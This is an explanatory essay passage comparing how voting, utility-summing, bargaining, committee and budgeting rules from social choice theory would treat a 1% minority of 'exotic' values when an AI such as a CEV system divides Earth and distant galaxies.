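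Yudkowsky rejected the idea of having programmers protect minorities by writing a list of rights into the AI. He argued that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong, and that imposing them would amount to taking over the world. He expected extrapolated humanity to adopt its own bill of rights. If it didn't, the most he would allow was a "Last Judge", one person who could look at the result and switch the AI off but not change anything.

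He also had second thoughts about the rules on coherence two days after writing them. If every change needed broad agreement, people would find it almost impossible to remove that requirement, and the programmers' first attempt might last forever. He decided that a sufficiently strong majority might have to be able to rewrite the whole procedure without compromising, and that the rules about preventing and steering belonged mainly to a world people might choose afterwards. This would stop a few stubborn people from holding everyone else back, but it would also let a large enough majority abolish the rules that would have allowed 1% of humanity to prevent the torture of simulated minds.

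## How different rules treat a one per cent minority

Yudkowsky never put his rules about coherence into numbers, so nobody can calculate from them how many galaxies a small minority would get. Simpler rules give exact answers, but for the same minority and majority these range from nothing to the whole reachable universe, including Earth.

Suppose humanity has to divide the near resources (Earth and the region around it) and the far resources (every other galaxy within reach). Let *x* be the fraction of near resources that goes to exotic values, and *y* the fraction of far resources. In a footnote, Nardo gives each type of value a utility, a number that is higher the better the outcome is by that type's standards:

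- mundane utility = 100(1 − *x*) + (1 − *y*)
- exotic utility = *x* + 100*y*

Suppose that 99% of people are mundane and 1% are exotic. Every mundane person gets 100 points if mundane values have all the near resources, and one more point if they have all the far ones too. Every exotic person gets 100 points if exotic values have all the far resources, and one more if they have all the near ones too. If mundane values get everything near and exotic values get everything far, everyone scores 100 out of a possible 101. Nardo calls this outcome "stratified utopia".

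The example simplifies a good deal. It assumes that everyone of a given type benefits from whatever goes to that type, which fits total utilitarians better than parents who mainly care about their own children. It also leaves out saturation: a mundane person here loses a point for every 1% of the near resources given up, though a real person might not miss 1% of the solar system unless it contained their village. The single point for far resources matters a lot because it is the majority's only reason to want distant galaxies.

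### Voting, drawing lots and dividing equally

In a majority vote, mundane people choose *x* = 0 and *y* = 0. They score 101 and exotic people score 0. Voting on near and far resources separately doesn't change the result, since the majority wants both. Ballots don't record that the far resources are worth 100 points to each exotic person and only 1 to each mundane person. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that a single comparison between two options can't distinguish a population that is indifferent from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences.

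Random dictatorship means picking one person at random and doing what that person wants. This has a 99% chance of producing the same result as the vote and a 1% chance of giving exotic values everything, including Earth. On average, exotic people score 1.01 and mundane people 99.99.

Equal shares give exotic values 1% of the near resources and 1% of the far ones. Exotic people then score 0.01 + 1 = 1.01, and mundane people 99 + 0.99 = 99.99. The lottery produces the same average scores, so anyone who judges procedures only by expected utility must rate the two equally.

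Most people probably wouldn't be as happy with a lottery as with a split. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) discuss a similar case, in which James is unsure whether to give his charity budget to poor people or to animals. The rule they study treats splitting the money as no better than tossing a suitably weighted coin for all of it, and they doubt that people who want to split it would be just as happy with the coin. That doubt seems stronger when Earth is at stake. Someone who would much rather give up 1% of everything than face a 1% chance of losing their home and family doesn't have the linear utility assumed in the example.

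Both procedures rest on an idea of fairness that *Fair mixing* (2017) expresses by giving each of *n* people 1/*n* of the decision power, so that a group of *s* people can claim *s*/*n* of it. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, by Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, discusses the same idea for a philanthropist who divides her donations in proportion to her confidence in different moral views.

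Equal shares are wasteful here, though. Exotic people own 1% of the near resources, which is worth 0.01 points to them and 1 point to each mundane person. Exotic people would trade this share for an extra 0.01% of the far resources, and both sides would be better off.

### Adding up everyone's utility

Another approach is to choose whatever makes the sum of everyone's utilities largest. Economists often defend it with Harsanyi's theorem, which derives adding from conditions on rational choice. For every 99 mundane people there is one exotic person, so the sum for a hundred people is

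99[100(1 − *x*) + (1 − *y*)] + [*x* + 100*y*] = 9,999 − 9,899*x* + *y*.

The sum falls steeply as *x* rises and increases very slightly with *y*, so it is largest when *x* = 0 and *y* = 1. Exotic people then get all the far resources, and everyone scores 100. The total is 10,000, only slightly more than the 9,999 it would be if exotic people didn't get those resources.

If exotic people are a fraction *p* of the population, they get the far resources only when 100*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* exceeds 1/101, or about 0.990%. In a world of 8 billion people, the threshold is about 79.2 million, and a 1% minority has 80 million. If 1% of that minority changed their minds, the rest would lose every galaxy. The change is this abrupt because all the utilities are linear. If each additional galaxy were worth a little less than the one before, the minority's share would shrink gradually.

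The threshold also depends on how much the majority values the far resources. If mundane people valued them at 10 points instead of 1, exotic people would have to make up more than 9% of the population. If mundane people didn't want those resources at all, a single exotic person would be enough.

### Putting utilities on one scale

All this assumes that one point means the same for everybody, which is hard to justify because of the problem of interpersonal comparison. A researcher might learn from the gambles Alice accepts that she prefers coffee to tea twice as strongly as she prefers tea to water. But no evidence of this kind would show whether she prefers coffee to tea more strongly than Bob prefers beer to vodka. Alice's utilities would describe her choices equally well if they were all multiplied by ten, but she would then have ten times as much influence on the sum.

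If exotic utilities are multiplied by some number *k*, exotic people get the far resources when 100*kp* is greater than 1 − *p*, so the threshold for *p* becomes 1/(1 + 100*k*). For a 1% minority, any *k* above 0.99 is enough. If *k* is above 9,900, the minority gets the near resources as well, because in every hundred people these are worth 100 points to each of the 99 mundane people and *k* points to the one exotic person. Any *k* between 0.99 and 9,900 therefore produces stratified utopia. The original scale, with *k* = 1, is only just inside this wide range.

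Normalization is a way of choosing *k*, and a choice that seems natural can settle the outcome in advance. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, give the example of total and average utilitarianism. If we set the two theories' stakes equal for choices about worlds with one inhabitant, total utilitarianism will dominate almost every real decision, because its stakes grow with population and the real world has billions of people. If we instead set them equal for worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ inhabitants, average utilitarianism will dominate.

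The same could happen with people. An AI might assume that a mundane person and a total utilitarian care equally about saving one village from a flood. But if the utilitarian values 20 billion galaxies full of villages in proportion to their number, *k* will be far above 9,900, and the mundane majority will lose Earth.

A common alternative is the zero-one rule, or range normalization, which gives each person's worst possible outcome a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1. In the example, both types' utilities already run from 0 to 101, so *k* stays at 1. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three views that someone applying such a rule might hold. They might believe that best and worst outcomes matter as much to one person as to another. They might think that some people have much stronger preferences, but that it would be unfair to let such a "utility monster" outweigh everyone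 else. Or they might think there is no fact about whose preferences are stronger, and want an equitable way to decide.

Range normalization favors people who sort everything into two categories. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show this with the example of Sophie, who is 99% confident in a utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% confident that lying is absolutely wrong. Under the second theory, all forbidden acts are about equally bad, so range normalization makes one lie as bad as forcing ten billion people to live in agony. Sophie must therefore tell the truth to a murderer who is looking for her family. A person who cared only about whether the Third Temple was built would have a similar advantage over someone with many moderately important wishes.

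Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively prefer to equalise the variance of people's utilities, which measures how widely each person's utilities for the possible outcomes are spread around their average. They think this comes closest to giving each person or theory an "equal say". Equalising variance gives less weight to two-category preferences than range normalisation does, and it could help people whose values saturate.

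Suppose a mundane person is satisfied in 99% of possible outcomes and miserable in the remaining 1%, while a total utilitarian's satisfaction rises evenly from the worst outcome to the best. Under range normalization, the difference between misery and satisfaction for the mundane person counts as much as the difference between the worst and best outcomes for the utilitarian. Under variance normalization, it counts about 2.9 times as much. The extra weight seems reasonable, because the mundane person has hardly any other stake in the decision.

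But someone has to decide which outcomes are possible and how likely each one is. Adding thousands of outcomes in which Earth is destroyed would change the spread of the mundane person's utilities, and therefore that person's weight, even if nobody would choose those outcomes.

### Nash bargaining between two types

Bargaining theory can avoid comparing utilities. In John Nash's 1950 version, each party has a disagreement point, which is what it gets if negotiations fail. The solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their disagreement points.

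Multiplying favours balance more than adding does. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* compares an option that gives everyone 2 with an option that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. For two people, the sums are both 4, but the products are 4 and 3. Multiplying one party's utilities by *k* multiplies every product by *k*, so the same agreement still comes out on top. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, explains that Nash's is the only rule with four properties:

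- Nobody could do better without someone else doing worse.
- Parties in identical positions get equal results.
- Rescaling a party's utility changes nothing.
- Removing options that the parties would not have chosen anyway changes nothing.

Nardo's footnote starts from a disagreement point at which each type of value has half of everything, and so scores 50.5. Nash's rule then gives mundane values all the near resources and exotic values all the far ones, so each type gains 49.5. The calculation is right, but it can't support the premise that the two types will have comparable influence, because it starts by giving them equal resources.

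If 1% of people are exotic, it is more natural to start from equal shares per person, which gives exotic people 1.01 points and mundane people 99.99. The best bargain leaves the near resources with mundane values, since exotic people will always accept a few more galaxies in return. With *x* = 0, mundane people score 101 − *y* and gain 1.01 − *y*, while exotic people score 100*y* and gain 100*y* − 1.01. The product to maximise is

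(1.01 − *y*)(100*y* − 1.01).

Setting its derivative to zero gives 102.01 − 200*y* = 0, so *y* = 0.51005. Exotic values get about 51% of the far resources.

The bargain gives exotic people 51.005% of the far resources, halfway between the two sides' limits of 1.01% and 101%. Exotic people would refuse less than 1.01% because they would do better keeping their equal shares. Mundane people want the last 1% of the near resources so much that they would trade as much as 101% of the far resources for it, which is more than exists.

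### Types or persons as the parties

The 51% comes from treating the two types of value as two negotiators of equal strength, even though one represents 99 times as many people as the other. A weighted version of Nash's rule corrects for this by raising each party's gain to the power of its weight before multiplying. Weighting by head count means maximising

(1.01 − *y*)^0.99 × (100*y* − 1.01)^0.01.

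The maximum is where 0.99(100*y* − 1.01) = 1.01 − *y*, so 100*y* = 2.0099 and *y* is about 0.0201, which gives exotic values about 2% of the far resources. Exotic people now get only a hundredth of the distance between the two types' limits, instead of half.

Kalai proved in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining* (1977) that weighted solutions are exactly those produced by applying the ordinary Nash rule to several copies of each party. If one exotic and 99 mundane people bargained individually, the product would include the mundane gain 99 times and the exotic gain once, which again gives 2%.

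Counting persons also avoids having to decide what counts as a type. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that under the weighted rule, dividing a moral theory's weight between two identical copies makes no difference. If types were equal parties, listing mundane values as nine types with the same wishes would cut the exotic share of the far resources from 51% to 11%.

Some rules fall between counting heads and treating each type as one party. Chae and Moulin (2004), in *Bargaining among Groups*, use general conditions on how groups should bargain to derive a family of solutions in which a group's power is proportional to its size raised to some power α. When α is 0, each type counts as one party regardless of size, and when α is 1, the rule amounts to counting heads. When α is one half, a group 99 times as large as another has about ten times its power, so exotic values get about 10% of the far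 resources.

CEV gives each person equal weight, so it seems to require counting heads. It is less clear that politics does, because groups often negotiate through representatives. Sethi and Yoo's *Group bargaining* models two groups dividing a fixed surplus, where a set majority of each group must ratify the deal. In the model, the total a group receives doesn't depend on its size but increases with the majority it requires, so a small movement in which 90% of members must approve a treaty could do better than a nation that needs only 51%. Millions of people may not be able to reach such agreements, but if two organised blocs ever negotiated over space, the smaller bloc's share might be closer to 51% than to 2%.

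### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different rule that gives every party the same fraction of its maximum gain and makes that fraction as large as possible. A party's maximum gain is the most it could gain from any agreement that leaves the others no worse off than at the disagreement point.

Starting from equal shares, the most a mundane person could gain is 0.9999 points, by paying only the 1.01% of far resources that exotic people insist on. The most an exotic person could gain is 98.9901 points, by taking all the far resources and a hundredth of 1% of the near ones. The solution therefore satisfies

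(100*y* − 1.01) / 98.9901 = (1.01 − *y*) / 0.9999,

which gives *y* = 0.5075. Exotic values get about 51% of the far resources again, and each side achieves about half of its maximum gain.

Unlike Nash's rule, this one doesn't give a group more for having more members. If 99 mundane people and one exotic person bargain individually, all the mundane people have the same maximum gain and achieve the same fraction of it, so the equation stays the same. *Invariance under Replication and Juxtaposition* (1989) credits Kalai with noticing that copying the parties leaves the solution unchanged. A 1% minority could therefore get half the far resources even when every person is a separate party.

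That depends on what the parties want. *Replication invariance of bargaining solutions* reports that the result fails if the members of a party can divide its gains among themselves however they like. The same happy galaxy can please a million total utilitarians. But if a million people each want the galaxy for blissful copies of themselves, one person's gain comes at the expense of the rest, and each hopes to get everything the group could win. If both sides can divide their gains like this, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution in the example falls from 51% of the far resources to exactly 2%.

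The two rules also treat saturating values a little differently. In one of Kıbrıs's examples, the European Union negotiates over a tariff with a country that wants to join. The Union's payoff falls linearly as the tariff rises from 0 to 1, while the country's payoff is the square root of the tariff, so each further increase is worth less to it. Nash's rule sets the tariff at 0.33, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule sets it at 0.38. If both payoffs were linear, both rules would set it at 0.5.

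If a person with linear values and a person with such square-root values divided a galaxy, the linear one would get 67% of it under the first rule and 62% under the second. The square-root one would still reach 58% and 62% of their maximum satisfaction, respectively. Both rules thus give more stars to the person who values each additional star equally, even when there is one person on each side.

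### What happens if there is no deal

The results so far assume that the parties get equal shares if they can't agree. Changing only this assumption can change what a 1% minority gets from nothing to all the far resources, even if the rule still weights the parties by head count.

If the majority simply votes when there is no deal, mundane people already score 101, the most they can get, so exotic people have nothing to offer them and receive nothing. If the fallback is a random dictatorship, the expected scores are the same as under equal shares, and so is the result of 2%. If everyone gets nothing without a deal, both disagreement points are 0, and Nash's rule maximises the weighted product of the utilities themselves. Even the head-count version of the rule then gives exotic people all the far resources, because when they have almost none, a few more galaxies multiply their utility many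 times over, while the majority's utility hardly changes.

The disagreement point is hard to choose because a procedure like CEV is not a real negotiation that could break down. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt face the same difficulty with moral theories, since there is no actual outcome that follows when two theories fail to agree. They also show that under some disagreement points, a theory in which someone has only 1% confidence can determine the whole decision. This happens when failing to agree would be disastrous by the favoured theory's standards but hardly any worse by the unlikely one's. A designer could therefore help a minority, without changing anyone's weight, by choosing a disagreement point that the majority dreaded.

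The outcome also depends on whether the parties bargain over everything at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is evenly divided between total utilitarianism, which makes the donation far more important, and common-sense morality, which makes the killing more important. If each choice is a separate bargain, she tosses a coin for each. If she combines them, she follows each theory on the choice that matters most under it, so she kills nobody and gives the money to reducing extinction risk.

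In the example with galaxies, separate bargains over near and far resources would give exotic values 1% of each, if the bargains started from nothing and weighted values by how many people held them. A single bargain over both would give exotic values all of the far resources and none of the near ones.

The product rule becomes even more extreme when choices are indivisible. Suppose the near and far resources each had to go entirely to one type. Giving both to mundane values would leave exotic people with a utility of 0, which makes the product 0. The rule would therefore give the far resources to exotic people, however few there were. *Fair Public Decision Making* (Conitzer, Freeman and Shah, 2016) studies groups that must settle several public issues at once. It finds that guaranteeing everyone a proportional share isn't always possible, but that maximising the product of utilities satisfies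 or approximates several weaker guarantees.

### The results side by side

The table assumes a 1% minority and, unless noted, bargaining that starts from equal shares. The figures for random dictatorship are averages over the lottery. The last column uses the five senses of "represented": being considered, having positive weight, changing the outcome, receiving a share, and getting most of what one wants.

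| Rule | Near resources to exotic values | Far resources to exotic values | Exotic score | Mundane score | Senses secured for exotic people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0 | 0 | 0 | 101 | Considered, weight |
| Random dictatorship | 1% | 1% | 1.01 | 99.99 | Considered, weight; the other three only with a 1% chance |
| Equal shares | 1% | 1% | 1.01 | 99.99 | All but the last |
| Sum of utilities | 0 | 100% | 100 | 100 | All five |
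| Sum, with *k* above 9,900 | 100% | 100% | 101 (before scaling) | 0 | All five |
| Nash, types as parties | 0 | 51.0% | 51.0 | 100.5 | All five, the last only just |
| Nash, weighted by head count | 0 | 2.0% | 2.0 | 101.0 | All but the last |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0 | 50.8% | 50.8 | 100.5 | All five, the last only just |
| Nash by head count, starting from nothing | 0 | 100% | 100 | 100 | All five |

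Mundane people have little reason to care which of these rules an AI uses, provided it doesn't draw lots for Earth or multiply exotic utilities by thousands, because they score at least 99.99 out of 101 under all the others. Exotic people can score anywhere from 0 to 100, depending on the rule.

Avoiding comparisons between people doesn't make the choice of rule neutral, either. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* points out that, apart from ties, any outcome in which nobody can gain without someone else losing maximises some weighted sum of utilities. In the example, if *k* is exactly 0.99, every possible division of the far resources gives the same sum, so the choice between the 2% and the 51% depends only on the bargaining rule.

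Several of the larger figures also depend on the minority being about 1%. If one person in a million were exotic, adding up utilities would give the exotic minority nothing unless *k* were above about 10,000. Nash bargaining weighted by head count would raise their equal share of 20,000 galaxies only to about 20,200. With types as equal parties, or under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, they would get about a million galaxies, 51 times their equal share but only 0.005% of the total. They would have only a millionth of the near resources to offer, and the majority would give up at most 101 millionths of the far resources for it.

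## What theorems about voting and fair division guarantee minorities

The galaxy example had one minority with one set of preferences. Social choice theory, the study of how groups combine preferences, includes theorems that cover every possible set. The most famous show that no procedure can meet several attractive requirements at once. These theorems guarantee small minorities very little, but newer results about committees and budgets guarantee them more.

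### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked how a society could combine people's rankings of several options into one collective ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions that such a procedure might have to meet:

- It works whatever rankings people have.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
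- If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does society.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences society always shares.
- How society ranks two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that when there are more than two options, no procedure meets all five.

One common proof shrinks a powerful group to a single person. A group is decisive if society prefers one option to another whenever all the group's members do. Humanity as a whole is decisive, by the third condition. Any decisive group of two or more people can be split into Reds and Blues. Suppose the Reds rank the options A, B, C, the Blues rank them B, C, A, and everyone else ranks them C, A, B. The Reds and Blues all prefer B to C, so society does too. If society also prefers B to A, the Blues have prevailed against everybody else. If it doesn't, it must prefer A to C,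 and the Reds have prevailed against everybody else. A further step shows that a group with this power over one pair of options has it over every pair. So one part of the split group is decisive, and repeated splitting leaves a single decisive person, a dictator.

Ruling out a dictator does little to protect minorities. A rule that ignored every utilitarian's ballot and counted everyone else's would have no dictator. Majority voting between two options meets all five conditions, yet a 1% minority that disagrees with everyone else loses every time.

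Relaxing Arrow's conditions doesn't necessarily help either. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that if a procedure keeps the other conditions but lets society be indifferent between A and B and between B and C while preferring A to C, it always creates an oligarchy. Society prefers whatever all the oligarchs prefer, and never goes against the strict preference of any one of them. If all of humanity belongs to the oligarchy, a single utilitarian or a single fanatic can block any plan, but utilitarians who are left out of the oligarchy can't block any.

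Arrow allowed only rankings because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. His theorem would not apply to an AI that could compare the strength of people's preferences, but the AI's designers would have to choose a common scale, and in the galaxy example that choice could determine the entire outcome.

### Harsanyi's theorem and very small weights

The economist John Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 comes closest to saying that every value receives weight. It assumes that each person, and society too, ranks gambles by their expected utility. It also assumes the strong Pareto condition: society is indifferent between two options if everyone is, and prefers an option if at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers the other. *A Measurement-Theoretic Modification of Harvey’s Aggregation Theorem* gives the conclusion as a formula, in which society's utility *U* is

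*U* = α₁*U*₁ + α₂*U*₂ + … + αₙ*U*ₙ + β,

where each *U*ᵢ is one person's utility and every weight αᵢ is greater than zero.

The proof starts from the assumption that society is indifferent between two options whenever everyone is, so society's utility can depend only on individual utilities. A fair coin toss between two outcomes gives each person an expected utility halfway between their utilities for those outcomes, and the same is true for society. The function from individual utilities to society's utility therefore maps midpoints to midpoints, so it must be a weighted sum plus a constant.

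But the theorem puts no lower limit on the weights. Suppose a population has 99 mundane people and one exotic person, whose weight is a billionth of a mundane person's. The far resources are then worth 99 points to the majority and a ten-millionth of a point to the minority, so the majority gets them. The exotic person's weight matters only when everyone else is almost exactly indifferent. The theorem therefore supports Nardo's forecast only to the extent that people with mundane values don't care about distant galaxies.

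*Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* notes that the original theorem allows some people to have more weight than others, and that equal weights require an extra assumption of equality. Under a weaker Pareto condition, which covers only cases where everyone strictly prefers the same option, some people's weights can be zero.

Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proves that a procedure that nearly satisfies the Pareto conditions stays close to a weighted sum, with an error of at most half the permitted violation. An error of that size matters little for large groups but could cancel out a tiny group's whole contribution. If utilities run from 0 to 1 and the permitted violation is 0.001, the error can reach 0.0005. With equal weights adding up to 1, a group making up one millionth of the population contributes at most 0.000001.

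### When people disagree about facts

Harsanyi also assumed that everyone agrees about how likely each outcome is. Suppose Ruth and Omar are deciding whether to send a probe to a distant galaxy. Ruth hopes the galaxy is inhabited and is 90% sure it is, while Omar hopes it is empty and is 90% sure it is. If they send the probe, each gains 1 unit of utility if their hope is confirmed and loses 1 if it isn't, and sending it lowers each person's utility by a further 0.1. Each expects to gain 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.7, so both want to send it. But whatever the probe finds, one person's gain cancels the other's loss, and their total utility falls by 0.2. A group that gives them equal weight must therefore reject the probe, whatever it believes about the galaxy, even though both of them want to send it.

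Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, proved that this problem is general. They assumed that a group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs and its values only on its members' values. They also assumed that the group adopts any belief all its members share, and never picks an option when everyone would prefer another. Under these conditions, the group must adopt one person's beliefs. Philippe Mongin later proved a related result in a framework where people's choices reveal both their probabilities and their utilities. If both differ enough from person to person, a group can respect unanimous preferences only by copying one member.

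Extrapolation would remove much of this problem. If Ruth and Omar knew whether the galaxy was inhabited, one of them would no longer want the probe, so there would be no unanimous wish to respect. If the AI didn't know either, it could extrapolate both of them using its own probability, and Harsanyi's theorem would apply again. But two people with the same evidence might still disagree about whether a digital mind is conscious, if they started with different assumptions about consciousness. The problem remains in full for ordinary democratic procedures, because people vote with whatever beliefs they have.

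*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) shows that a group can be perfectly rational if it combines values by a weighted sum and beliefs by a weighted geometric average. To take that average, the group multiplies people's probabilities together, after adjusting for weight, and rescales the results. This can give a small minority great power, because if one person with any weight gives a possibility zero probability, so does the group, even if billions of others think it likely.

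### Private spheres

Another way to protect minorities is to give each person some matters to decide alone. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proved that this can conflict with unanimity. If at least two people each have the final say over at least one pair of options, no procedure can respect every unanimous preference and avoid cycles for every possible combination of individual preferences.

Suppose Agnes and Boris own a galaxy each, and there are enough settlers for only one. Agnes would like both galaxies to stay empty, but if settlers must go somewhere, she wants them in hers, where she can keep the cities small. Boris wants the settlers to go somewhere, preferably to Agnes's galaxy, which has better planets. Agnes has the final say on whether her own galaxy is settled or both stay empty, and she chooses empty. Boris has the same say over his, and he chooses settlers. Any other outcome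 would override one owner's decision, so the settlers go to Boris's galaxy, although both owners prefer Agnes's.

Agnes and Boris could solve this with a binding agreement that she will take the settlers and he will leave his galaxy empty. The problem arises only because each cares about what the other does, so someone who cares only about their own family and village will never cause it. A total utilitarian cares about every galaxy, whoever owns it, so a private sphere leaves almost everything the utilitarian values under other people's control. Sen's condition is also very modest, since a right to choose the colour of one's own walls would satisfy it.

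### Honest voting and lotteries

Voters don't always report what they want. Suppose 49% of people want to auction the galaxies, 48% want equal shares, and 3% want to give them all to a utilitarian project but prefer equal shares to an auction. If the plan with the most votes wins, the 3% do better to vote for equal shares. Equal shares will then win by 51% to 49%, but the ballots will show no support for the utilitarian project.

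Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that under almost any voting rule, somebody can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. This is true of every rule that uses people's rankings, involves no chance, allows three or more possible winners and has no dictator.

Gibbard then showed that if a rule may use chance and nobody can gain by lying, it must be a lottery over simple rules, in each of which either only one voter can affect the result or only two outcomes are possible. If the rule must also choose any option that everyone ranks first, and there are at least three options, it must be random dictatorship, in which one randomly drawn ballot decides the outcome. Voters have no reason to lie under random dictatorship, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then no other ballot counts.

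Gibbard's theorem doesn't require everyone to have an equal chance, though. A lottery in which utilitarians had no chance of being drawn would give voters just as little reason to lie.

If everyone's ballot is equally likely to be drawn, drawing a separate ballot for each galaxy would make the result much less risky. With 20 billion draws, a group making up one millionth of the population would expect 20,000 galaxies and would very probably get within about 300 of that number. Each of the world's 8 billion people would expect 2.5 galaxies and have about an 8% chance of getting none.

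Lotteries are still wasteful. In the galaxy example, random dictatorship left both types of people worse off on average than stratified utopia did. *Funding Public Projects* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2020) cites Hylland's 1980 proof that every efficient procedure is open to misreporting unless it is a dictatorship. CEV might avoid this choice between honesty and efficiency, because the AI would work out people's wishes from their minds rather than their ballots.

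### Seats on a committee

Justified representation is a minimum standard of fairness for elections that fill several seats. *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) begins with an example of how approval voting can leave a large minority without a seat. Voters approve as many candidates as they like, and the *k* candidates with the most approvals win the *k* seats. If 51% of voters approve one set of *k* candidates and the other 49% approve a set with no candidates in common, the majority's candidates win every seat.

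A committee with *k* seats provides justified representation if, in every large enough group whose members all approve the same candidate, at least one member approves of somebody on the committee. With *n* voters, a group is large enough if it has at least *n*/*k* members. With 8 billion voters and 100 seats, that is 80 million people. With a million seats it is only 8,000, roughly the student survey's guess for how many highly engaged effective altruists there could be.

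Such a committee always exists, and a simple procedure finds one. Each round elects the candidate with the most approvals among the remaining voters, then sets aside the voters who approved that candidate. Suppose that, after *k* rounds, there were still *n*/*k* unrepresented voters who agreed on a candidate. That candidate would have been available in every round, so each winner must have had at least *n*/*k* supporters among the remaining voters. The *k* rounds would then have set aside all *n* voters, so no such group can remain.

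The guarantee depends on a group's members agreeing on candidates. If 8,000 utilitarians split evenly among a thousand candidates, each approving only one, every candidate would have eight supporters, and a million-seat assembly could include none of them. Skowron (2026), in *Robust Proportionality Axioms for Additive Utilities*, observes that large groups with preferences that match closely enough are rare in practice. *Individual Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (2021) also points out that a group counts as represented even if only one of its members is. In a group of exactly 80 million, the other 79,999,999 might approve of nobody on a committee of 100.

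Justified representation can also give small groups far more than their share of seats. In an example from Aziz and colleagues, 98 voters approve candidates A and B, one approves C and one approves D. The procedure just described fills three seats with A or B, then C and D, so 2% of the voters get two-thirds of the seats. A stronger version of justified representation prevents this by requiring that, if a group is *m* times the minimum size and agrees on *m* candidates, at least one member approves of *m* people on the committee.

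Proportional approval voting meets this stronger standard. It gives a committee one point for a voter's first approved member, half a point for the second, a third of a point for the third and so on, and chooses the committee with the most points. In Skowron's example, three voters approve A and B, two approve C, and there are two seats. Choosing A and B scores 3 × 1½ = 4½, while choosing A and C scores 3 + 2 = 5. The minority gets a seat because its first representative adds 2 points, while a second representative for the majority would add only 1½.

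An even stronger standard, the core, also protects groups whose members only partly agree. A committee is in the core if no group could use its proportional share of the seats to elect candidates whom every member would prefer to that committee. Suppose there are three camps of 80 million utilitarians each, and each pair of camps approves a different candidate. Together the camps deserve three of 100 seats, and electing all three candidates would give every member two representatives. A committee that gave each member only one could satisfy the earlier standards, but it would not be in the core.

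For years nobody knew whether such a committee always existed. Becker, Greger and Peters (2026), in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections*, proved that it does, using a voting rule and a proof that the AI model GPT-6 Astra found. Each voter has one unit of imaginary money, pays some of it to winners they approve of and keeps the rest in reserve. The reserve must be at least as large as any single payment. No winner may receive more than *n*/*k*, and the supporters of any losing candidate must together hold less than *n*/*k* in reserve.

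Suppose a group wants to replace the committee with its own slate. Each member can move their payments from dropped winners to new candidates and use their reserve to support at least one extra candidate, so each member can put at least one whole unit behind the slate. The slate's candidates can't collect *n*/*k* each on average, so the group must be too small to deserve that many seats.

A seat doesn't guarantee influence, however. If the committee decides by majority, one utilitarian among 100 members can speak and still lose every vote 99 to 1.

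### Dividing a budget

Galaxies are easier to share than seats because people can divide them much more finely. If each person can direct a fraction of the total, even a minority of one can get something.

Brandl and colleagues recommend applying Nash's product rule to public spending. If α% of people value only certain projects, this rule spends at least α% of the budget on those projects. This holds because each person can be credited with an equal share of the spending, split among projects in proportion to the utility the person gets from each, so nobody's share goes to a project they consider worthless. The spending can be divided this way because, once the product is as large as possible, moving money between two funded projects can't increase it. If the budget were the reachable galaxies, the rule would spend at least 2.5 of them on projects that any given person valued.

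People can also do better by pooling their shares than by spending them separately. Suppose one of two donors likes a bird sanctuary and a museum, and the other likes the museum and a choir. If the first gives €10 to the sanctuary and the second gives €10 to the choir, each sees €10 go to something they like. If both give their €10 to the museum, each sees €20 go to something they like.

The guarantee is weaker than it looks for total utilitarians, because they probably see some value in almost anything that makes people happy. A new football stadium would count as a project they value, even though the same money might do a million times more good by utilitarian standards if spent on something else. Brandl and colleagues prove that a stronger guarantee, that each person's share goes only to their favourite projects, is incompatible with efficiency.

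A different difficulty arises when a project, such as a shrine, can use only so much money. Kroer and Peters (2025), in *Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps*, report that the product rule then loses its fairness properties. They show how to compute a fair alternative, the Lindahl equilibrium. Each person faces their own imaginary prices for the projects, and at those prices everyone would choose the same overall budget with their equal share of the money. *The Core of the Participatory Budgeting Problem* (2016) uses this equilibrium to find budgets in the core. If every member of a group preferred another plan, each would find it too expensive at their own prices, so the group's combined shares couldn't pay for it.

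Many real projects must be funded in full or not at all. Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron (2020), in *Proportional Participatory Budgeting with Cardinal Utilities*, imagine a city called Circleville whose residents vote on how to spend $400,000. Everyone votes for projects in their own district, and Northside has the most people. If the most popular projects win, Northside gets the whole budget and the 280,000 residents of the other three districts get nothing.

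The method of equal shares gives each voter an equal part of the budget. A project can go ahead only if its supporters have enough money left to pay for it, and they share the cost as evenly as possible. In a world of 8 billion people, a village of 500 could pay for any project that cost less than one part in 16 million of the budget. Local values that cost little to satisfy do well under this rule, but a group that wants something its members can't afford may get nothing.

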